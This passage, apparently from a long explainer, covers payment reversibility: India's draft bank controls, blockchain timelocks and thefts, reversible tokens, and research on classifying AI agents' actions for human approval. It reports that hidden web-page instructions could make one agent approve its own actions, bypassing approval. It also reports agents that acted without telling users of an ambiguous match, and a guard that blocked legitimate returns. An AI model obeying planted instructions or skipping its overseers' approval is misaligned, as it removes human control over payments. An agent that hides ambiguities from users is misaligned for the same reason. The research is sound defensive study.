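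In April, RBI had acknowledged two problems with requiring approval by a trusted person. A transfer would take longer if that person was unavailable, and someone with no legal interest in the account would effectively control payments from it. In Ireland, a bank that suspects fraud can contact a customer's trusted person, but that person has no power to decide.

RBI designed the arrangement for customers who might be deceived, but it would also suit payments by an AI agent. The bank would ask for approval based on the amount, even if the agent failed to identify the payment as large. When Operator bought Fowler's eggs, by contrast, the check depended on the agent. An agent could still avoid the bank's check by splitting a large payment into smaller ones.

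### The exemption for UPI

The draft exempts merchant payments and recurring payments from the trusted person's approval, as the April paper did. It also exempts all payments through the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), the instant payment system that most people in India use to pay from their phones.

The UPI exemption leaves a large gap. The delay proposed in April would have covered person-to-person UPI transfers above ₹10,000, but under the draft these transfers need neither a delay nor a trusted person's approval. If the scammer learns that the teacher needs her daughter's approval for bank transfers, he can ask for the money by UPI instead, up to whatever limit applies.

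Reversibility can't justify this exemption. RBI argued that merchant payments could be left out because banks check merchants and buyers can often seek a chargeback, but neither protection applies when the teacher sends money to a stranger by UPI. RBI also named UPI among the systems that are too fast for banks to intervene in time. Convenience is a more likely reason for the exemption, since people use UPI for so many everyday payments.

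### The stop switch and spending limits

Every bank covered by the draft would also have to offer a "stop switch" that blocks all payments the customer initiates. According to Mithun MK, it would also prevent anyone from setting up a new recurring payment or registering the account with another company's UPI app. The account could still receive money, and existing recurring payments, loan instalments and bank charges would continue. Before making payments again, the customer would have to pass a security check at least as strict as the one for turning the switch on.

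The switch does not recover money already sent. If the teacher realises at 3:10 p.m. that the caller was lying, she can stop a second transfer, but the first is already final unless her daughter had to approve it. For someone using an AI agent, the switch would work like the halt procedure that Knight lacked. But if the agent had already set up a recurring payment by mistake, the owner would have to cancel it separately.

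In April, the RBI noted that customers might turn on such a switch by accident and block payments they needed to make. It also warned that the controls might fail if a fraudster gained temporary access to the customer's device.

Limits work even if no one notices a problem. Under the draft, customers could cap the size of each payment, the daily total to one recipient, and the daily total through one payment channel or all of them. In Yadav's example, a customer sets a limit of ₹20,000 a day for a recipient, which would apply even if the bank's own limit was higher.

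With that limit, the bank would let the teacher send the scammer only two payments of just under ₹10,000 in a day, so she would lose about ₹20,000 instead of ₹180,000. The scammer could give her more account numbers, but a limit on her total daily payments would stop that too. He could still try to persuade her to raise the limits, since she sets them herself.

New accounts would start with digital payments switched off. After a customer turned them on, the bank would limit transfers for the first 24 hours. Like Singapore's waiting period, this limit would apply when the risk may be higher, whatever the customer has chosen.

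### Who bears the loss

Most of the draft would take effect on 1 July 2027, though banks could adopt it earlier. It covers public and private sector banks but exempts some smaller types of bank, including regional rural banks and payments banks. The public can comment until 14 December 2026, so RBI may still change the draft.

A broader definition of bank negligence would apply sooner, from 1 January 2027. It would cover failing to send required alerts, respond promptly to complaints or enforce the controls a customer has chosen. If the teacher's bank let a third payment through despite her ₹20,000 limit, she would have a stronger case for compensation, though Yadav notes that any refund would depend on the circumstances.

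Business Standard welcomed the draft but argued that customer controls could not address every kind of fraud, and that banks should also detect unusual payments and freeze stolen money quickly. It reported that India's Supreme Court, in a recent digital arrest case, had pressed for banks to suspend transfers that did not fit a customer's past behaviour and to compensate victims when poor checks contributed to the loss.

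A trusted person's approval might make compensation harder to get. If the daughter approves the ₹180,000 transfer because she believes the same story as her mother, the bank can argue that it notified the right person, waited for an answer and followed it.

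## Delays and approvals on blockchains

Under India's first proposal, a payer could have cancelled a payment because the bank would still have held the money. No bank holds a payment on a blockchain, the shared record behind a cryptocurrency, so any delay has to be part of the software. Programmers have added delays to many blockchain services, mostly to hold back changes to the software, and some have tried to make payments reversible.

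### Why a confirmed transfer stays where it is

CelaCare, a medical technology company, wanted to pay a business partner $1 million in USDC, a stablecoin designed to hold a value of one dollar per token. An executive typed an 8 instead of a B in the recipient's address, and the money went to an address that has never sent a transaction. Once the network accepts a transfer, no operator has the authority to change the record (Hopkins, 2026, *Court says Circle owes nothing for $1m of USDC*).

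Circle, the company that issues USDC, can block an address from moving its tokens, but it declined CelaCare's request to do so. CelaCare then sued, arguing that Circle should replace the tokens just as a company must replace a lost share certificate. On 7 December 2026, a US appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case. It held that the replacement rule covers paper certificates, and that CelaCare had paid the exchange where it bought the tokens, not Circle. The court did not find that Circle was unable to freeze the address.

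In rare cases, the companies that run a network's computers intervene. White, in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack*, describes how the operators of Cosmos Hub stopped the network for about 24 hours in 2026 and moved 1.73 million tokens out of an attacker's wallet. The attacker had already moved another $1.8 million to a different blockchain. Stopping the network also stopped everyone else's payments, so operators are unlikely to do it to correct a typing error.

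### How a timelock works

A timelock is code that makes an approved action wait a set time before it can run. It is common in decentralised finance, or DeFi, where programs on a blockchain provide services such as lending. The action is usually a change to one of these programs or a transfer from its shared funds:

1. Someone proposes the action.
2. The people with authority approve it, by voting or by signing with their secret keys.
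3. The timelock queues the exact instructions, which anyone can read on the public record.
4. After the delay, someone triggers the action, unless it has been cancelled.

A typical delay is 48 hours, according to Basis Desk's *Why DeFi Uses Timelocks and Security Councils* (2026), an AI-generated explainer. During that time, customers who dislike a change can withdraw their money, even if they cannot stop the change.

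The code determines who can cancel. At Compound, a lending service, the person who made a proposal can cancel it until it runs. Other services give this power to a security council, a small group whose members must sign together. Some councils can also skip the delay in an emergency.

A timelock therefore requires human approval first, followed by a cancellation period.

### Compound's delayed repair

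Compound pays its customers rewards in its own token, COMP, whose holders vote on changes to the software. On 29 September 2021, an approved change called Proposal 62 altered how the program divided the rewards. According to a programmer quoted by NewsBTC, the code used "greater than" instead of "greater than or equal to" in two places. The program started paying some customers far too much. That evening, The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* (2021) reported that customers' deposits were safe.

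Compound's developers knew about the error within hours but could not stop the payments. BeInCrypto reported that every change needed two days of review, three days of voting and two days in the timelock. According to Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards*, the process was meant to prevent anyone from rushing through malicious code. But it imposed the same delay on proposals to stop payments as on proposals to take money.

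| Date in 2021 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 29 September | Proposal 62 takes effect and the overpayments begin |
| 1 October | Losses reach about $70 million |
| Before the repair | Someone triggers a transfer of another $68.8 million into the faulty program |
| 6 October | Cancellation of Proposal 63, which would have paused the rewards |
| 8 October | Proposal 64, the repair, takes effect |

The $68.8 million came from a reserve that topped up the rewards, according to Crypto News Australia's *DeFi Protocol Compound Finance Looks to Restore Confidence by Passing Repair Bug*. Added to the original $80 million, it brought the total at risk to nearly $149 million, though customers did not claim all of it. CoinMarketCap reported that after voters approved a repair, it had to wait two more days, with up to $43 million still exposed. Nobody voted against Proposal 64, according to Compound's newsletter.

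Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, asked recipients to return 90% of the money and keep the rest as a reward. He threatened to tell the tax authorities about anyone who refused, then called his message "bone-headed". Several people returned tokens, but Compound, like Citibank, had to ask for them.

Compound's delay had also failed to prevent the error, since Proposal 62, which introduced it, had gone through the same process. Compound could have avoided much of the loss if a pause had taken effect immediately, as with India's proposed stop switch, while other changes still had to wait. A pause would have held up some legitimate rewards for about a week, a minor harm compared with losing tens of millions of dollars.

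### Beanstalk's unused day

Beanstalk, a stablecoin project on the Ethereum blockchain, also let its users vote on changes. On 16 April 2022, an attacker submitted a proposal that would send the project's assets to the attacker. An emergency procedure allowed a proposal to run after 24 hours if it had enough votes.

The Beanstalk Farms attacker had very few votes until the last moment. Nearly 28 hours after the proposal appeared, the attacker took out loans lasting a single transaction, including about $350 million in a stablecoin called Dai, used the money to gain voting power, and passed the proposal. The 28-hour figure comes from the timeline in *Beanstalk Farms Lost $182 Million Due To The Governance Mechanism* (hjklvfr, 2022), a copy of an entry in a database of attacks.

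CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* puts the total loss at about $182 million, which includes Beanstalk's own tokens, and the attacker's profit at $76 million. *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), by the project's developers, Beanstalk Farms, puts the other assets stolen from users at about $77 million.

The proposal was public throughout, but nobody stopped it. The developers shut down voting and paused the system soon after the theft, so they could apparently have done so a day earlier had they understood the danger. Under the rule being tested, the transfer would have counted as cancellable during that day and needed no human approval.

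Beanstalk's delay also came too early. It ran before the decisive vote, when the proposal had little support and may have looked unimportant. Compound's timelock starts after the vote, when anyone watching knows that the action will run unless someone intervenes. If Beanstalk's delay had also followed the vote, its users would have had a day to respond after the theft was approved.

A delay is still worth having if people can act during it. In April 2026, attackers took over the security council of Drift, a DeFi service, and made 31 withdrawals in 12 minutes. Halborn, a security company, estimated the loss at $285 million. Drift had removed its timelocks a few days earlier, and Halborn thought a delay could have given the council time to detect and reverse the malicious changes.

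In November 2026, a bookkeeping fault at Arcus Labs allowed someone to withdraw about $2.23 million too much, according to EconoTimes' *Arcus Uses Reserves to Cover 2.23 Million USDG Shortfall* (2026). Limits on transfers between blockchains delayed a separate request for about $3 million long enough for it to be cancelled.

### Bybit's false screens

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, kept much of its customers' money in a wallet that needed three of six authorised people to sign each transaction. On 21 February 2025, three of them approved what looked like a routine transfer, but hackers linked to North Korea had altered the software that displayed it. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said all the signers had seen the correct address, according to Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe's transaction security*.

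The transaction they actually signed gave the attackers control of the wallet. Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025) reports that the attackers emptied it of about $1.46 billion within 13 blocks, the batches in which Ethereum records transactions. At 12 seconds a block, that is just over two and a half minutes.

Bybit's signers were looking at a false screen, unlike Citibank's three approvers, who had misunderstood an accurate one. Requiring all six signatures would have added little protection if everyone had used the same software. A signer needed to check the transaction on a separate device, using a program that the attackers had not altered.

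A timelock could have given Bybit another chance to stop the theft. The queue would have held the real instructions, whatever the screens displayed, and staff could have compared them with the transfer they meant to make. An exchange moving its reserves can usually wait a day. But staff who read the queue through the same altered software could have approved the theft a second time.

*Binance hacked for an estimated $6.3 billion in record crypto theft* (Dent, 2026) reported that hackers took that amount from the exchange in October 2026, surpassing the theft from Bybit, until then the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. The next day, *Binance confirms major hack with more than $2.5bn frozen* (Euronews, 2026) reported that about 40% of the money had been frozen. Freezing stops a thief from spending the money but doesn't return it to the owner.

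### Reversible tokens with judges

*ERC-20R and ERC-721R* (Wang, Wang and Boneh, 2022) proposes adapting the two most common Ethereum token standards so that judges could return tokens to a victim. Each transfer would be open to dispute for a limited period, such as four days.

Suppose a thief steals the New Mexico manufacturer's secret key and sends himself 20,000 reversible tokens, worth $20,000. The process would be:

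1. The manufacturer requests a freeze, and provides evidence and a deposit.
2. A random group of judges, perhaps twelve, decides within a day or two whether to freeze the tokens.
3. Both sides present evidence in a trial that could last weeks or months.
4. The judges either return the tokens to the manufacturer or release them to whoever holds them.

The thief may have moved the tokens before the freeze. If he kept 10,000 and sent 5,000 to each of two other accounts, the program would freeze those amounts in all three. One of the receiving accounts might belong to an honest exchange, which would then have part of its money frozen.

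The judges would receive the same pay whichever way they voted, and their identities would stay secret until they had all voted, to make bribery harder. A manufacturer that made a weak claim would lose its deposit.

A victim has less than the full four days to report a theft, because the program checks that the transfer is still within the dispute period when it carries out the freeze, not when the victim asks for it. If the judges take two days, the manufacturer has only two days to notice the theft and report it.

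The design is also better suited to theft than to an agent's mistakes. Wang and her co-authors cite a $36 million transfer lost to a mistyped address as one reason for reversibility, but a freeze request must include evidence of an unauthorised transfer. If the manufacturer's agent used the firm's own key to pay an honest supplier ten times too much, the judges would have to decide whether the payment was unauthorised.

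### What reversibility costs the recipient

The main objection is that recipients cannot rely on money that someone may take back. A 2018 design let the sender recall a payment within 30 days without giving a reason. A customer could pay someone for a job, wait for them to finish it, and take the money back on day 28. The Stanford design avoids this by requiring evidence and a decision by judges, but the recipient still has to wait to be sure of the money.

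Suppose a supplier receives 20,000 reversible tokens and wants to exchange them for ordinary ones. A careful buyer would not pay until the four days were over, because the buyer would bear the loss if the judges took the reversible tokens back.

Wang and colleagues replied that two reversible tokens could be exchanged immediately, because if one side of the trade were reversed, the other side could ask to reverse its part too. They expected this to encourage other tokens to become reversible. Immediate exchange helps little while most tokens are not reversible. They also pointed out that the supplier could immediately spend any tokens it had held for more than four days.

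In a follow-up with researchers at Circle, *R-Pool and Settlement Markets for Recoverable ERC-20R Tokens*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) accepted more of the objection. They thought that many DeFi services would refuse tokens that could still be taken back, and proposed that investors fund a pool and take over the risk for a fee. Their example used a shorter period of 24 hours. If the estimated chance of a reversal was 1%, the supplier could exchange its 20,000 tokens for at most 19,800 ordinary ones.

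The fee might have to be much higher. A thief could bet against the pool's own shares, steal reversible tokens and exchange them there, then profit again when the reversal made the shares fall. The researchers calculated that if a thief could bet against up to 10% of the shares, the pool would have to pay less than 91% of face value to keep this attack from being more profitable than stealing ordinary tokens. The supplier would get less than $18,200 for its $20,000 to avoid a one-day wait, so most suppliers would surely wait.

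In a second version, individual investors would decide which tokens to buy and at what price. There would be no pool shares to bet against, but each investor would bear the whole loss from a reversal and would charge for that risk.

### Circle's refunds

Circle's *Refund Protocol* (2025) instead holds the buyer's money in a program before the seller can collect it. Kaili Wang, who worked on both earlier papers, was one of its two main developers.

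If the goods don't arrive, the buyer can ask the seller for a refund and, if the seller refuses, ask an arbiter. The arbiter sets the waiting period and can order a refund, but only to an address that the buyer named when paying. If there is no refund by the end of the waiting period, the seller can collect the money without the arbiter's permission.

The seller can also get paid early if the arbiter agrees, usually for a fee. In Circle's example, an arbiter holds back only 5% of a seller's receipts. On a $20,000 sale, the seller could use $19,000 immediately, less the fee. If the seller later owed a refund it could not cover, the arbiter could pay the buyer and recover the money from the seller's future sales, but it would bear the loss if the seller went out of business.

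Circle acknowledged several weaknesses. A dishonest arbiter could buy something through another address, keep it and approve its own refund. Each payment also needs its own entry, so collecting a balance made up of 100 payments costs about ten times as much as collecting the same balance from ten payments. This would be a particular problem for agents that make many small purchases.

Later in 2025, Circle's president, Heath Tarbert, told the Financial Times that the company was considering some reversibility on Arc, its own blockchain. Unlock Blockchain's *Stablecoins & Payments* explains that Arc would allow a payment in the other direction if all parties agreed, leaving the original transfer on record. An honest supplier might agree to return an overpayment, but a thief has no reason to. Protos' *Circle rarely freezes stolen funds but wants reversible transactions* objects that quick finality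 is one of the main attractions of stablecoins.

### Where the proposals stand in 2026

*Circle publicly releases Arc blockchain to institutions* (Lucy, 2026) reports that Circle opened its Arc blockchain to the public in September 2026. Circle promotes Arc as making transactions final in less than a second. *Circle CEO Describes Arc Project to Settle AI-Agent Payment Disputes* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in October, Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, described a plan for AI and human arbitrators to settle disputes over work done by AI agents, but did not say that the service was available.

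*Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) proposes giving agents' purchases a refund period of at least 30 days by default, with part of each seller's receipts held in reserve. A seller that takes in $1,000 a day and has 10% held back for 30 days would always have about $3,000 in reserve.

*Accord* (2026) would have randomly chosen jurors settle payment disputes. In its example, three jurors decide whether a client should get back $2,000 held for a freelance job, and either side has 72 hours to appeal. Starting the dispute costs $20, which is 1% of that payment but would be half the value of a $40 order. The design can protect only a limited amount of money, because someone with enough at stake could afford to bribe the jurors or gain control of the jury pool.

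*SoK* (2026), a survey of stablecoin use in shops and online, finds that ordinary stablecoin payments still have no built-in chargebacks and that refunds depend on the application the buyer uses. So if an agent made two $500 USDC payments to the same seller, one through a refund program and one directly, its owner could dispute only the first.

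## Classifying AI agents' actions by whether they can be undone

Software that follows the rule under test must decide before making a payment whether anyone could reverse it. The same question applies when agents send emails, edit records and place orders. Since 2025, several research groups have proposed ways to sort an agent's actions by reversibility, mostly to decide when the agent should stop and ask a person.

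### Magentic-UI's action guard

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe an experimental Microsoft agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. Its developers mark each type of action in advance, and a component called the action guard applies the marks:

- **Always irreversible**, such as uploading a file: the user must approve.
- **Never irreversible**, such as scrolling: the action goes ahead.
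- **Maybe irreversible**, such as clicking a button: a language model judges whether the user must approve.

Most web payments fall into the "maybe" group, because the same kind of click can open a product page or send $20,000. The check therefore depends on how well the model interprets the page. Operator itself had to detect that it was about to buy Fowler's eggs, whereas Magentic-UI uses a separate judge for this check. Mozannar and colleagues did not report how often the judge was right.

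In one study, 12 people used an AI agent for an hour on tasks that included ordering a pizza. Four participants specifically wanted to approve payments. Six thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a cart, which a shopper can undo with another click. Two others preferred more approval requests than necessary. The study recorded which actions participants wanted to be asked about, but did not test whether they would catch a bad payment. One participant noticed that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website and decided to trust it anyway.

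The researchers also tried 24 attacks, such as web pages with hidden instructions for the agent, and none succeeded against the default settings. When they switched the protections off, hidden instructions could make the agent log in to its own control page and approve its own actions, bypassing human approval.

The test did not measure the action guard's effect separately from that of the other protections, which included a browser with none of the user's saved logins. An agent that pays bills needs access to an account, so it would lose part of that protection.

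### Five classes and a cautious default

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, replace the three marks with five classes, each with a suggested policy.

| Class | When it applies | Suggested policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| Restorable | The agent's side can put everything back exactly | Act, then tell the user |
| Compensable | A known further step gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within a budget approved earlier |
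| Hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
| Irreversible | Nobody can recall the result or make up for it | Never act without approval |

An action is restorable only if it meets three requirements:

- A full record of the earlier state exists.
- The agent can restore that state with the authority it already has and no one else's help.
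- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change.

A completed bank transfer meets only the requirement for a record. The bank has a record of the New Mexico manufacturer's balance before the payment, but the supplier has already received the money, and the manufacturer can't take it out of the supplier's account.

When an action has several effects, its class depends on the one that is hardest to undo. Any action the software does not recognise counts as irreversible. This default is safe but could lead to many approval requests, because developers seldom publish how to recover from an agent's mistakes. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 papers and other public documents about agents. Of these, 40 clearly described how the agent uses tools, but only six clearly described where approval takes place, and only two clearly described recovery. Companies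 may have controls they don't publish, but someone classifying tools from public documents would often have to guess.

The software can also use the details of an action to classify it. It starts with the class for the tool's broadest effect and lowers that class only if the details match a specific safer form. At Citibank, such a rule could have treated the principal as leaving the bank unless all three fields named the wash account.

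However, the classes assume that a tool does what its instructions call for, which Knight's router did not.

### Disagreement over the labels

Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help draft labels for 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to other software. They labelled 333 tools (62%) as having no effect and 115 (21%) as irreversible. These shares are not directly comparable with Anthropic's earlier finding that only 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible, because Waghmare and Sufi counted each tool once, however often agents use it.

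The protocol lets a tool's maker mark it as read-only or destructive, but has no mark for an action that someone could compensate for. Waghmare and Sufi translated these marks into their own classes for 481 tools, and the results differed from their own labels for 118. For 61 of those, the difference would change whether the agent had to ask for approval. Nobody has established which set of labels is right.

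Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148. There wasn't enough evidence to rate the other two, both Stripe payment tools, one for setting up a recipient and one for converting currency. Only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the registry. Sufi classed 67 of the remaining tools as harder to undo than the registry did, and six as easier.

| Registry label | Tools rated | Ratings that matched |
| --- | --- | --- |
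| No effect | 34 | 28 |
| Restorable | 31 | 1 |
| Compensable | 16 | 5 |
| Hard to recover | 33 | 11 |
| Irreversible | 34 | 30 |

The ratings matched for 85% of the tools labelled "no effect" or "irreversible", but for only 21% of those in between. Many payments, including card purchases and scheduled transfers, belong in these middle categories. If an agent must ask for approval before any action rated compensable or worse, using Sufi's ratings instead of the registry's would change this requirement for 38 of the 148 tools, including 30 of the 31 that the registry called restorable.

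These figures don't measure the registry's accuracy. Sufi helped write the study and, for 139 of the tools, approved in batches ratings that an AI had proposed. The differences often came from unstated assumptions, such as whether an outsider might have seen the change or who would carry out the recovery. A company would have to settle those questions before it could apply the classes consistently.

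### What the guard would have stopped

Waghmare and Sufi tested the classes on 2,158 recorded runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. The runs came from two sets of simulated tasks: AgentDojo, which tests whether instructions hidden in data can take over an agent, and τ²-bench, in which the agent deals with customers. For each recorded action, the researchers worked out whether a given rule would have required approval.

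The researchers compared their guard with a read/write rule, which requires human approval before any change, and with a rule that requires it only before severe actions. Attackers had achieved their goal in 47 runs, and the researchers could link 29 of these to a particular action.

| Rule | Harmful actions held for approval, of 29 | Requests in 1,209 harmless runs | Successful harmless runs without a request, of 770 |
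| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severe actions only | 9 | 1,087 | 312 |
| Read/write rule | 18 | 1,895 | 118 |
| Reversibility guard | 29 | 1,904 | 119 |

The guard would have held all 29 harmful actions, compared with 18 for the read/write rule. The other 11 all came from simulated workplace chat, and the guard held them because it treats opening a web page as a possible leak once the agent has read other data. When the researchers counted web visits as ordinary reading, the guard held only 18. Its advantage therefore came from tracking where information might go, which has little to do with whether someone can reverse a payment.

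In the banking tasks, each of the two rules would have held all six harmful actions and asked for approval eight times in 16 harmless runs. The rule for severe actions also caught all six. The sample is small, but it gives no sign that sorting actions into five classes protects a bank account better than asking before every change.

The guard also did not reduce interruptions. Across all harmless runs, it would have requested approval nine more times than the read/write rule, an increase of about 0.5%. Both rules averaged almost 1.6 requests per run. Classifying actions reduces requests only when an agent makes many changes that it can undo exactly, and agents seldom did so in these tasks. Most changes involved things like customers' orders and bookings, so the guard requested approval for nearly everything that the read/write rule did.

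Waghmare and Sufi tried to make more actions restorable by simulating a backup before the agent added text to a file. Only 15 of 59 such additions qualified, and 14 of those were in runs where an attacker had planted instructions, so the backups avoided only one approval request in the harmless runs. Requiring approval only for severe actions cut requests by 43% but missed 20 of the 29 harmful actions. A budget for compensable actions, which the researchers did not include, might have avoided more requests.

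The replay also can't show how much harm the guard would prevent. In 18 of the 47 successful attacks, the researchers could not identify the harmful action, so nobody knows whether the guard would have caught it. A live agent might respond to a refusal by trying another method, whereas the recording continues unchanged. A user who approves all requests without checking them would also have let all 29 identified harmful actions through.

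### When undoing an action causes new damage

In a separate experiment, Waghmare and Sufi had software edit a file on an agent's behalf and then simulated a colleague changing another paragraph. In all four versions of the test, restoring the copy saved before these changes removed the agent's edit but also erased the colleague's work. A more careful method kept the colleague's change. If both edits were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

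Stock exchanges limit cancellations partly for this reason, and the same problem could arise in the manufacturer's accounts. Suppose its agent enters the wrong bank details for a supplier, and a colleague later corrects the supplier's address in the same record. Restoring the old record would fix the bank details but bring back the old address. It also wouldn't recover payments already sent to the wrong account.

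Another experiment showed that an action's name may not be enough to classify it. The researchers typed text into a web form, closed the tab without saving and reopened it. The text came back in the Chromium and Firefox browsers they tested but not in Safari, so "Close tab" could be restorable on one computer and not on another. "Pay invoice" is just as ambiguous, because whether a firm can take back a payment depends on how it pays. Yet the sample code for *revoco*, an open-source tool for controlling agents that pay invoices, includes invoice payment in a grant described as "only do things we can take back".

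### Searching for a way back

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), designed for small language models, looks for a way to undo an action before letting the agent proceed. Someone first writes a catalogue of how the tools in a given field, such as airline bookings, can undo one another. When the agent proposes a change, POLAR searches the catalogue for a sequence of steps that would reverse it, checks those steps against current records, and scores each one from 0 to 1.

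| How the catalogue describes the action | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Another tool undoes it exactly | *w* |
| The action can undo itself while a stated condition holds | *w* if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool makes up for it at a loss | *w* × (1 − loss) |
| It uses something up for good | 0 |
| It affects someone or something outside the system | 0 |

Here *w* is the catalogue writer's confidence in the entry. The sequence gets the lowest score among its steps, and POLAR blocks the action if that score is below 0.80.

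Suppose an agent tries to buy a $500 ticket with a $50 cancellation fee. If the writer's confidence is 0.9 and the loss is the fee as a share of the price, the score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.81, and the purchase goes ahead. With a $75 fee, the score falls to 0.765 and POLAR blocks it. A $500,000 booking with a $50,000 cancellation fee would also score 0.81, although the firm could lose a thousand times as much. The score measures the loss only as a share of the price, so it needs a separate limit on the dollar amount.

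Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated airline, retail and telecoms tasks. It improved the average score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and task type. In the airline tasks, four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two strongest models scored lower with POLAR, and one dropped from 0.66 to 0.54.

Retail scores fell for five of the six models. For one model, the score fell from 0.46 to 0.21, and POLAR blocked 150 attempts to process returns and 103 to process exchanges. A return undoes a purchase, but POLAR blocked returns because they affected someone outside the system. The researchers think that blocking legitimate requests may explain the lower scores, but they did not label which requests were legitimate.

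The airline gains may not have come from the search either. Kang and colleagues also tested a version that accepted only exact inverses. The airline catalogue contained none, so this version refused almost every change. It still improved one model's score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same set of tests. Blocking nearly every change can probably raise the score of a model that often makes wrong ones. The study therefore doesn't show that searching for a way to undo a change works better than refusing almost all changes.

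POLAR also never carries out the recovery steps it finds. A catalogue might correctly list "request return" after "send instant transfer", but the supplier's bank could still refuse.

### Changing a task halfway through

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, use reversibility to decide what an agent should do when the user changes their mind partway through a task. They define four classes:

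- **Idempotent** actions leave the outside world unchanged, such as reading a file. The word more often describes an action that has the same effect however many times someone repeats it.
- **Reversible** actions have an exact inverse, such as creating and then deleting a file.
- **Compensable** actions have no exact inverse, but a further step makes the result acceptable. Their example is a ticket that the buyer can cancel for a fee.
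- **Irreversible** actions have no compensation, or only at a prohibitive cost. One example is a settled financial transaction.

If a new instruction conflicts with something the agent has already done, the agent can easily undo a reversible action but has to pay to make up for a compensable one. If the action is irreversible, the agent can't fully carry out the new instruction. These results follow from the definitions, so a more capable model can't avoid them. Avoiding them requires changing the tools, for example by adding a way to cancel, or leaving irreversible steps until the end.

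Zhai and colleagues also measure the share of an agent's tools that are idempotent or reversible. An agent with nine tools for reading invoices and one for instant transfers would score 0.9. They infer that at least a tenth of its actions would carry unavoidable costs, but this holds only if the agent uses every tool equally often. The measure also ignores how much money each transfer moves.

The method finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new instruction, compensates for it and plans again from there. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, it scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality, close to the 3.17 for undoing whatever could be undone and starting again. It discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps, compared with 11.41 for a full restart. Classifying actions therefore limited the work the agent had to redo after a change. The experiment did not test whether the classes could show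 which actions a person should approve beforehand.

### Four financial actions under these schemes

Suppose the New Mexico manufacturer's agent drafts an invoice, schedules a transfer, refunds a customer's card payment and sends an instant transfer. If the agent worked in a browser, Magentic-UI would probably mark all four actions as "maybe irreversible", since each ends with a click. The table applies the other schemes' definitions to the same actions.

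| Action | Five classes | POLAR | Four classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draft an invoice | Restorable | Exact inverse, if the agent can delete the draft | Reversible |
| Schedule a transfer | Restorable or compensable, until the deadline | Exact inverse, if the agent can cancel | Reversible until the deadline |
| Refund a card payment | Hard to recover | Outside effect, so blocked | Irreversible, unless the customer will pay again |
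| Send an instant transfer | Hard to recover or irreversible | Outside effect, so blocked | Irreversible |

A draft invoice is easy to classify as reversible, because nobody outside the firm has seen it and the agent can delete it. Waghmare and Sufi would call emailing the invoice to a customer irreversible, even though a mistake in an invoice usually does less damage than a mistaken payment.

Whether a scheduled transfer is restorable depends on whether the bank counts as an outsider. On a strict reading, it does, so the transfer is not restorable once the bank has received the order. If the bank counts as part of the firm's payment system, the transfer is restorable. Under the suggested policy, the agent can act alone if the transfer is restorable. Otherwise, it has to ask unless it has a budget.

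A transfer's class also changes once its cancellation deadline passes, but a check that runs only when the agent schedules the transfer will always classify it as cancellable. The software would have to check again before the deadline, or at least tell someone that the deadline is close.

The instant transfer could fall into either class, depending on how much weight to give a return request that the supplier's bank can refuse. It requires human approval in either case.

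### Refund and restoration

A refund reverses a sale, but it is also a payment that can go wrong. If the agent refunds $500 to the wrong customer, the manufacturer has to persuade that customer to pay it back. Software that treats every refund as a safe reversal would let the agent send this money without approval.

Even a full refund may not undo all the effects of a mistaken payment. Suppose the manufacturer has $22,000 in its account on Friday and owes $10,000 in wages on Monday. Its agent sends $20,000 to a supplier by mistake, leaving $2,000. On Monday the firm is $8,000 short, so it pays its staff late. The supplier returns the full amount on Tuesday, but some employees may already have missed their own payments.

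Card payments can come closer to restoration if the shop acts early. A shop often first gets an authorisation, which places a hold on the buyer's money or credit, and collects the payment later. Salesforce's *Payment Authorization Reversal Service* describes how software can cancel an authorisation and release the hold. At that point the shop has not collected any money, but the buyer couldn't spend the held amount during the hold. Once it has collected the payment, the shop has to send a refund instead.

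Payment software may call a payment "reversible" when it can be refunded. In Moneyhub's *Payment Refunds*, a guide for developers, the label "isReversible" means that the system has stored the payer's account details so that the money can be sent back later. The developer has to request this before the original payment. The label doesn't give the payer a right to recall the money, so an agent that relied on it to decide which payments need approval could skip approval for a payment that only the recipient's side can return.

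A firm applying any of these schemes would need to record who can start the reversal, how long they have and what they would get back, not just that a refund is available.

### Agents that know they can undo an action

Telling an agent that it can undo an action may make it less careful. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents requests such as cancelling a flight for a named passenger. The search results showed one matching reservation but listed the total as two. The agent could open the other reservation or ask the user which one to cancel.

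In one test with 13 older agents, the researchers made the action reversible and supplied a tool to restore the record. Agents that had held back became more likely to act. That would be reasonable if they then told the user about the second match while the action could still be undone. But of the 12 agents that acted, 11 mentioned the match in at most half of the runs where they acted. The newest Claude and GPT models always checked the second reservation in the main experiment and never acted on the wrong assumption, but the researchers did not test them on the reversible version.

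Suppose the manufacturer has two suppliers called Martinez Supply. An agent might schedule a $20,000 transfer to one of them without mentioning the other, because the owner can still cancel it. The owner would then have several days to cancel but no reason to suspect that the agent might have chosen the wrong supplier.

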